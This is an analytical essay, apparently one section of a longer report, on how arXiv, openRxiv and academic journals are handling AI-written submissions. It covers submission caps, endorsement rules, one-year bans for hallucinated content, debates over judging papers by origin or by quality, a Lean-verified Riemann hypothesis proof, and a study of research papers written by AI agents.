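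Banning reviewers from using LLMs may not have made much difference to the scores. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 ICML submissions in which average scores differed by 0.002 points between Policy A, which banned LLM use, and Policy B, which allowed some. Either many Policy A reviewers ignored the ban, or the help allowed under Policy B had little effect on reviewers' judgment. Average scores can't show whether the written reviews were equally useful, since a careful review and a generic one can give a paper the same score.

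## How are preprint servers limiting AI-written submissions?

arXiv lets authors use AI as long as they disclose it and the paper meets its standards. The job of turning away bad papers falls to its moderators, who are volunteers. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv introduced four restrictions to reduce their workload. Only one of them requires evidence that an AI wrote anything.

### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

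On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. The Decoder reports that authors have to send proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv said it was receiving a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. The claim is plausible because an LLM can write a passable survey from a list of abstracts, but arXiv published no figures to support it.

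Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested the claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written*. They used a language model to sort computer science papers into reviews (including position papers) and non-reviews, then ran Pangram on a sample of 100 papers from each month. Both steps used only titles and abstracts.

| Computer science papers on arXiv, 2025 | Reviews and position papers | All other papers |
|---|---|---|
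| Estimated number | About 12,000 | About 141,000 |
| Share that Pangram flagged | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated number with AI-generated text | 4,783 | 26,801 |

arXiv was right that reviews are more likely to contain AI text. But there are so few of them that the other papers with AI text are almost six times as numerous. (The last row doesn't quite match the first two, which would give about 5,200 and 32,900, but the ratio is about six either way.)

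arXiv's rule works as a crude detector that flags a paper for being a review. By the published totals, it would catch 15% of the papers with AI text and wrongly flag 6% of the others, and only 40% of the papers it flagged would contain AI text. These figures are a worst case, because arXiv still accepts reviews that a journal or conference has accepted. Even so, a rule aimed at one type of paper works well only if most of the unwanted papers are of that type. It isn't enough for unwanted papers to be common within the type. Authors can also switch types, now that an AI agent can run a small experiment and write it up.

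Limits on review and position papers burden some fields much more than others. Such papers made up about 49% of arXiv's Computers and Society category, compared with 2% of computer vision. Surveying the literature and arguing from it are ordinary research in some fields, so a rule meant to reduce AI text will mostly affect authors in those fields, whether or not they use AI.

Elazar and Antoniak's figures have some weaknesses. When they ran Pangram on the full text of the papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them, so many authors seem to have used an LLM mainly for the abstract. Their second method, which estimates AI use from the adjectives in a whole group of papers, estimated that 13.1% of reviews from before ChatGPT contained AI text, compared with 1.9% of other papers from that period. They corrected for this and still found more AI text in reviews. Pangram flagged none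 of the pre-ChatGPT papers.

The bigger problem is that Elazar and Antoniak could study only the papers that arXiv had posted. They asked for data on submissions and didn't get it. If moderators were already rejecting many AI-written surveys, they were spending more time on them than the posted papers suggest, and the rule may save more work than the table implies.

### An endorsement for new authors

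Until January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv needed only an email address from an academic institution. arXiv now also requires them to get an endorsement from an existing author, Gault reports. In mathematics, authors may get an endorsement automatically if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page.

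A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv will have little trouble meeting this rule, but an independent researcher, or someone at a university where nobody uses arXiv, may not know anyone to ask. The rule makes it harder to open accounts under invented names, which matters more now that arXiv limits how much each account can submit. It doesn't stop an established author from submitting ten chatbot-written papers a month.

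### A one-year ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. His post repeated arXiv's existing policy that authors are responsible for any errors, plagiarism, incorrect references or misleading content that an AI tool introduces into their papers.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". A text detector's score would not meet that standard. Hallucinations are false details an LLM makes up, such as a citation to a nonexistent paper. A leftover LLM comment also counts, for example a note telling the author to replace placeholder figures with measured results.

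arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report ones that are already online. The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm the evidence and that authors can appeal. After the year is up, a banned author can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will then accept only papers that have passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, and it typically lifts this condition after three of them.

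arXiv usually holds all of a paper's authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. A co-author who never checked the references could therefore lose a year too. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted the paper, though it might also suspend that person itself.

Sigurðsson describes the ban as enforcement of existing rules. Like ICLR's policy, it relies on evidence that an accused author can respond to, and it doesn't catch authors who check what the LLM wrote. Few papers contain such evidence. In early 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 had a fabricated reference. At that rate, arXiv's 40,363 submissions in September would have included about 146 papers with one. arXiv's rate could easily be higher, since the biomedical papers were already published, but even ten times the biomedical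 rate would be less than 4% of submissions.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that arXiv may not be able to enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson acknowledges that, although plenty of tools could help, testing one and building it into arXiv's system takes a lot of work, and the tool soon goes out of date as AI changes and authors adapt.

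### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit at most two new papers per calendar month. This limit covers all subjects combined and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. 闻乐 (2026) explains in an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that rejected papers count because moderators have already spent time on them. Each person can also have at most three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024, as theHigherGeometer (2026) notes in a summary of the rules on Mastodon.

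arXiv limited prolific submitters before this, but left it to each moderator's discretion. Boboris writes that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few people well above it. AI has made that limit unclear. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

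arXiv's other argument is fairness. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that the small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv's complaints include thin papers, dense AI-written ones and "salami papers", which slice one study into several articles.

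Someone who submits 20 papers in a month takes about as much of the moderators' time as ten people who submit two each. A detector would reduce that work only if it flagged the right papers, and a person would still have to check its flags. A cap of two papers a month stops 18 of the 20 before a moderator opens them. Rewording the text with a humanizer doesn't get around the cap, and the cap doesn't need updating when a new LLM comes out. It also limits human-written salami papers (one study split into several), which a text detector would let through.

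arXiv can enforce its cap of two submissions a month without accusing anyone of using AI, so the cap can't lead to false accusations. It also gives authors a reason to check their work, because a rejected paper uses up one of their two slots. Before the cap, authors lost almost nothing by submitting a bad paper. But the cap doesn't help arXiv identify good papers. An author can still submit two worthless papers a month, and one with three excellent papers has to wait to submit the third.

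### Whom the cap wrongly burdens

Avasthi gives examples of people who will reach the limit through no fault of their own. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, a student may want to post several thesis chapters, and many researchers have conference deadlines. If a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, its author loses half of that month's allowance. Withdrawing a paper before arXiv announces it doesn't use a slot, so Avasthi expects cautious authors to withdraw papers that moderators might have accepted.

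People with co-authors can mostly avoid arXiv's limit by taking turns submitting. telescoper (2026), a blog that relayed arXiv's announcement, predicts that large collaborations will do this, and Avasthi says that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits. A group of five can submit ten papers a month, while someone working alone can submit two. A paper mill with enough endorsed accounts could do the same. TMLR's yearly limit applies to the papers each person authors, whoever uploads them, so taking turns wouldn't help there.

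Avasthi also objects to the cap in principle. Researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi still considers this human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. arXiv set the limit according to how much its volunteers can read, so the pace at which science enters the record depends on their working hours, and the people who work fastest reach the limit first. Avasthi thinks arXiv should have used AI to handle the extra papers instead of imposing a cap. The essay discloses that Claude organised it from a list of grievances and ideas.

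arXiv's case is that many of the extra papers aren't adding much science. Boboris writes that many of the submissions arXiv now receives don't meet its requirements. If so, letting them all in would slow down the good papers that are waiting behind them. arXiv also presents the cap as temporary, although Avasthi points out that it has given no criteria for lifting it beyond a promise to monitor and adjust.

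Avasthi overstates the objection about pace. The cap applies to each submitter, not to arXiv as a whole, and 24 papers a year is more than most researchers write. The complaint about targeting is stronger, because if a small share of authors causes the trouble, it seems unfair to restrict everyone, especially in fields that have grown much less than AI. But moderators, who were already struggling to keep up, would have to judge people one at a time to find those authors. Raising the limit for authors with a good record might be a reasonable compromise, though it would give newcomers another disadvantage.

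Avasthi's main alternative is to ask for evidence of how the research was done, such as raw data, code and version histories. Papers that link their claims to such records would move quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. Software would check, for example, whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. Honest researchers already have most of these records, while someone who invents results would have to forge them.

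This would help more against fabrication than against weak research, because complete records can show that somebody ran an experiment, but someone still has to judge whether it was worth running. FARS, the automated research system, kept code and logs for its papers, but reviewers still rated the papers poorly.

### The first month under the cap

Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions for October 2026, about 4% more than in September. At the previous two years' average growth rate of about 2.8% a month, the total would have been about 41,500. The cap therefore had no visible effect on total submissions in its first month, although the total might have been higher without it.

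If arXiv enforced the limit all month, those papers came from at least 21,076 submitters, so they weren't just the work of a few people flooding the server from their own accounts. Some prolific authors probably had co-authors submit for them, and others may have been replaced by new submitters. The total doesn't indicate how much of each happened.

arXiv wanted the cap to free up moderators' time, so the number of support tickets, the share of papers that moderators reject and the wait before a paper appears would be better measures of its effect than the number of submissions. If those measures improve, the cap could be working even as submissions keep rising.

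### How bioRxiv and medRxiv differ

openRxiv runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine. Its statement of 20 October 2026, openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), sets no general cap. openRxiv says that it doesn't aim to penalise AI use, and notes that AI helps many researchers draft their papers, particularly those who aren't native English speakers.

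It does require every author to be a verifiable human affiliated with an organisation that openRxiv can contact about alleged fraud or misconduct. This makes authors easier to hold accountable, but it could exclude independent researchers, much as arXiv's endorsement rule can.

openRxiv requires authors who use AI to review the work and contribute to its interpretation. It may decline a paper if there is evidence that they didn't, such as large numbers of fabricated references or a Discussion that is entirely AI-generated. Fabricated references are easy to check for, but an entirely AI-generated Discussion is much harder to identify, because a text detector can't show whether the author thought about what the LLM wrote. A Discussion that an LLM phrased from the author's detailed conclusions could look the same as one the author never read.

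openRxiv uses automated tools to screen submissions, but its staff make every decision, and authors can appeal. This is closer to arXiv's practice than it may sound. Elazar and Antoniak learned from a contact at arXiv that software does the first sorting by title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides about the papers it flags.

The penalties differ more. arXiv can ban an author for a year over one paper with hallucinated references, whereas openRxiv's statement lists only further review and rejection. openRxiv also reserves the right to limit how often particular authors submit, which is the targeted approach Avasthi wanted arXiv to take.

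openRxiv can probably afford this approach because it has fewer problem papers. It says that its servers haven't yet had the deluge that other archives are experiencing, though AI-assisted submissions are increasing. arXiv can also ask particular authors to submit less often, but it added a general limit when its moderators fell behind.

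## Should a paper be rejected for being AI-written or for being bad?

In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The acknowledgments at the end of the article mentioned Claude's part. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, reports that the editor hoped to start a debate on questions such as how prominently authors should disclose AI use. Later that month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

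The ban applies to future submissions regardless of quality, so it is based on their origin. openRxiv, by contrast, doesn't aim to penalise AI use.

### The case for counting origin

In Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But nobody has time to test every argument, so readers need evidence about which ones are worth testing. Schwitzgebel counts human authorship as such evidence, because experts choose their words with a feel for the subject that LLMs lack. Even if a person and an LLM produced the same text, knowing that the person wrote it would give a reader more reason to study it.

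Schwitzgebel also doubts that approving a text is as good as writing it. Once a sentence is on the page, it's easy to accept a word that is only roughly right. An author who approves a whole draft this way is responsible for claims they never quite decided to make.

Dale Miller, commenting on the post, objects that publication in *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of a paper's quality that knowing a human wrote it adds little. This is a good point about readers, but an editor has to decide what to send to review before that evidence exists. Newport's *Easy is Overrated* cites an analysis in which editors eventually accepted 3.2% of papers with high AI use and 12% of those with low AI use. The editors didn't know how much AI was used in each paper. An editor who rejected every high-AI paper unread would have lost about one acceptable paper for every 31 rejected, and saved the time spent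 on the other 30. Some editors would accept that loss, but they would still have to assess the low-AI papers, 88% of which were not accepted either.

Undisclosed AI use can hurt authors who didn't use an LLM. One reader of Schwitzgebel's argument used to work through difficult passages because they assumed the author had meant something by them, but is no longer confident of that with text from Claude. Sag compares this to the "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, and owners of good cars stop selling. If readers similarly trust all writing less, authors have less reason to take care.

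Patrick Lin, another commenter, avoids anything written with AI because he has more to read than he can get through. LLM users can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them, which would be a reason to read selectively even if the arguments were fairly good.

BJPS (2026), the AI policy of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, treats philosophy as done "by persons, for persons" and aimed at understanding as well as truth. On this view, the journal could be wrong to publish even a brilliant paper if an LLM wrote it. The journal calls its approach precautionary and expects to revise it. To protect authors' confidentiality, it also forbids referees and editors from sharing manuscripts with any AI, including Pangram, the best-known tool for catching violations.

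Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's own words but warns against formally requiring them because, without a public way to verify authorship, a journal has to rely on pledges and editors' hunches, which favour authors the editors already trust. Plagiarism is easier to police because an accuser can produce the original.

### The case for judging only the work

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, wants editors to stop investigating who wrote a manuscript. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) argues that a journal's job is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Double-anonymised review already hides the author's identity because identity has no bearing on the manuscript's merits.

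Schuklenk's answer to the worry about accountability is a guarantor, a named person who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who faces professional consequences if they aren't. The guarantor could sign for a paper that an LLM drafted. But signing a paper is as easy as producing one, and Schuklenk describes authors who submit two or three article-length manuscripts a week. The guarantee would deter them only if someone checked some of the papers and the penalties were serious.

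Peter Singer, a philosopher who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, takes a similar view in a column that Your Democracy reposted as *why reject the best?*. If the best available reviewers agree that an AI-generated article meets the journal's standard, he sees no reason to reject it. But he wants contributors to be honest about its origin by describing their role, from author down to "corresponding agent", someone who only submits the article and deals with the editors. The journal would check that description with Pangram and publish the detector's estimate beside the article. Singer concedes that this works only while detectors stay ahead of humanizers.

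The Marc Sanders Foundation will try judging entries without being told whether entrants used AI. Its one-time prize in philosophy of mind will permit AI use and require entrants to remove any remark that would reveal whether they used it (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). The foundation is also keeping its traditional prize.

### Munger's proposal

Kevin Munger proposed in December 2026 that editors reject bad AI-generated articles "because they are bad". His reasons are mostly practical. Editors have full discretion over desk rejections, so they don't have to prove that an LLM wrote an article. A publisher that won't let them enforce its AI policy can hardly stop them from rejecting poor writing.

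Editors also have little time. Munger guesses that taking a paper through review takes an editor about 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it. If a desk rejection takes 15 minutes, review takes five hours of the editor's time, plus the reviewers' work. Munger therefore sees aggressive desk rejection as the only hope against the flood of submissions, and suggests a quick test of whether the prose meets the standard of academic research. An editor can reject a paper that fails this test without mentioning AI.

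Munger doesn't object to AI itself, and is helping to edit a special issue on the assumption that authors will use AI at every stage, but they must verify the output and it must be good. Munger's other suggestion is to screen every article with Pangram. Unlike rejecting papers on quality, this would require journals to build another company's product into their procedures, and Munger's colleague Drew Dimmery fears that the product would stay there long after it stopped working well.

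Munger recognises these papers by their "Claude-ese" and then gives the prose as the reason to reject them. An editor who is tired of the style may call it bad when it is only familiar. The author would then hear that the writing was poor and have no chance to answer the suspicion that an LLM wrote it. When authors work in a second language, an editor might reject their unaided English as clumsy and an LLM-polished version as Claude-ese.

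APS's *AI Revolution or Revulsion?*, which collects the views of psychology journal editors, contains a better criterion. Under it, an editor would reject a manuscript written in AI style with no original ideas, but original ideas in the same style are a different matter. Originality takes longer to judge than prose, though, so Munger's quick test depends on how well the writing predicts the rest of the paper.

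### Is polished prose still a sign of merit?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared the output of authors who adopted LLMs with that of similar authors who had not, before and after the month of adoption. The study used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, taken from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities. To detect LLM use, the team compared the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in rewrites by GPT-3.5. An author counted as an adopter from the first month in which this method flagged one of their abstracts.

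Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. It rose more for authors who probably write in a second language, whom the team identified, rather crudely, by name and workplace. The increase ranged from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

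These percentages are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that the way the study dates adoption can produce a rise by itself. The month before an author's first flag can't contain a flagged paper, and months without one tend to be months with few papers. If an author's papers arrive at random at an average of *μ* a month, and the detector flags each with probability *p*, then

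expected output in the month before the first flag = *μ* × (1 − *p*).

After the first flag, the average is *μ*. With one paper a month and a 30% chance of a flag, output appears to rise 43%, from 0.7 to 1 paper a month, although the author has changed nothing.

Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis and got an average rise in output of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got about 45%. Random flags gave about 35%, and running the detector on a period before ChatGPT gave about 12%. They don't deny that LLMs may raise output, but this design can't measure by how much. The gap between groups could also be partly an artefact. By the same formula, a group whose papers have a 20% chance of being flagged would show a false rise of 25%, and a group with a 40% chance would show 67%.

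This criticism doesn't apply to the study's finding about prose, which doesn't depend on when authors adopted LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The team found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

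Complex writing isn't necessarily good writing, and a window of at most 18 months is short for peer review. Reviewers may also have disliked the AI style itself. Still, complex writing in an abstract was a mildly good sign in human-written papers and a bad sign in LLM-assisted ones, so an editor who cares only about quality would need some idea of who wrote the abstract to interpret it.

All of these data predate current models. Kusumegi and colleagues note that their study period ended before reasoning models and AI research tools arrived, and the reversal may have grown, shrunk or disappeared since. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which measured changes in scientific writing, found that the systemic effect of LLMs on research remains limited.

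### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge reports setting the direction by combining two ideas in a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A journal that rejected substantially AI-generated work would have to reject this proof.

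Editors wouldn't need to trust Alpöge or Claude, because their proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes four checks that the proof passed. Software compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed every file through Lean's core checker. A second, independently written checker then accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein also explains why the Lean statements express the hypothesis, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless. A 76,000-line version posted five days later also passed.

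The proof would also fail Munger's test, because there was no prose to judge. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it came without a human-readable paper and that the Lean checks don't explain it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, is unfinished and relies on the Lean version for its main inequality. By the standard of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, something important is still missing, and Alpöge agrees that the work of understanding and explaining the proof lies ahead.

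On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI found problems in it within hours. Knowing that a person wrote it did not help in telling which proof was right. But few submissions resemble either proof. No program can check whether a survey asked sensible questions or a historian read the sources fairly, so in most fields people still have to judge the work.

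### Two research projects that agents ran

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried something closer to a normal submission. They took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

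The agents did good engineering but poor research. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faults in rented computers and supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. But one agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent studied traits that looked hand-picked. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems during the project, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

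Munger's test would have worked well here. The reviewers found both papers hard to follow, even after the team had asked for a more readable version, and NeurIPS would have desk-rejected both for exceeding its page limit. A rule against AI-written papers would also have stopped them.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

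Expert grading took days, and no journal can do that for every submission. Ordinary review is much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Anyone who wants papers judged on quality has to accept that chance plays a large part in borderline decisions.

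### What each check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | Cost | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | An LLM probably wrote or heavily reworded the text | A small fee per paper, plus staff time for appeals | Authors who used permitted language help; reviewers, when humanized text gets through |
| Paper-level measures | Some parts of the paper don't connect | Little computing, but someone has to interpret the score | Authors with an unusual style or field; reviewers of weak papers that an LLM has tidied |
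| Reference check | The cited works exist | Little for existence, hours to see whether they support the claims | Authors who cite obscure works; readers misled by real but irrelevant sources |
| Data and code | The analysis produces the reported numbers | Preparation by authors, plus computing and a skilled checker | Authors with confidential data; readers of reproducible but pointless work |
| Questions to authors | The author understands the paper | Staff time, or an automated interview | Authors who are nervous or less fluent; co-authors asked about someone else's part |

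Enforcing a rule about whether AI wrote a paper requires something like a text detector. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) notes that even the best detectors don't distinguish well between AI-generated and AI-enhanced text, so many of their mistakes fall on second-language authors, who stand to gain the most from language help. Paper-level measures are better suited to rejecting papers for being bad, since they point to faults an author can fix, but they correlate too weakly with reviewers' scores to decide close cases.

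Both sides can support reference checks, because a fabricated source is a good reason to reject a paper whoever wrote it. Reviewers don't reliably catch fabricated sources. Prindle Institute (2026) describes a published medical ethics commentary in which a critic, Arandjelović, found invented citations and others that didn't support the claims they were cited for. The reviewers and editors had apparently missed both problems. Software can detect an invented citation by searching for the source, but somebody has to read a real source to see whether it supports the claim.

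Both papers by agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would probably have passed a check of data and code, even though their experiments were badly chosen. Such a check also can't be applied to most philosophy papers, because they have no data or code.

From January 2027, TMLR plans to ask authors questions about their work. This could stop guarantors from signing for papers they don't understand, without anyone having to establish who wrote the text. But Alpöge, who is still working to understand the Riemann proof, might not be able to explain every step of it. A journal could accept the machine checks of the proof instead of answers, an option it wouldn't have for a paper in medicine or law.
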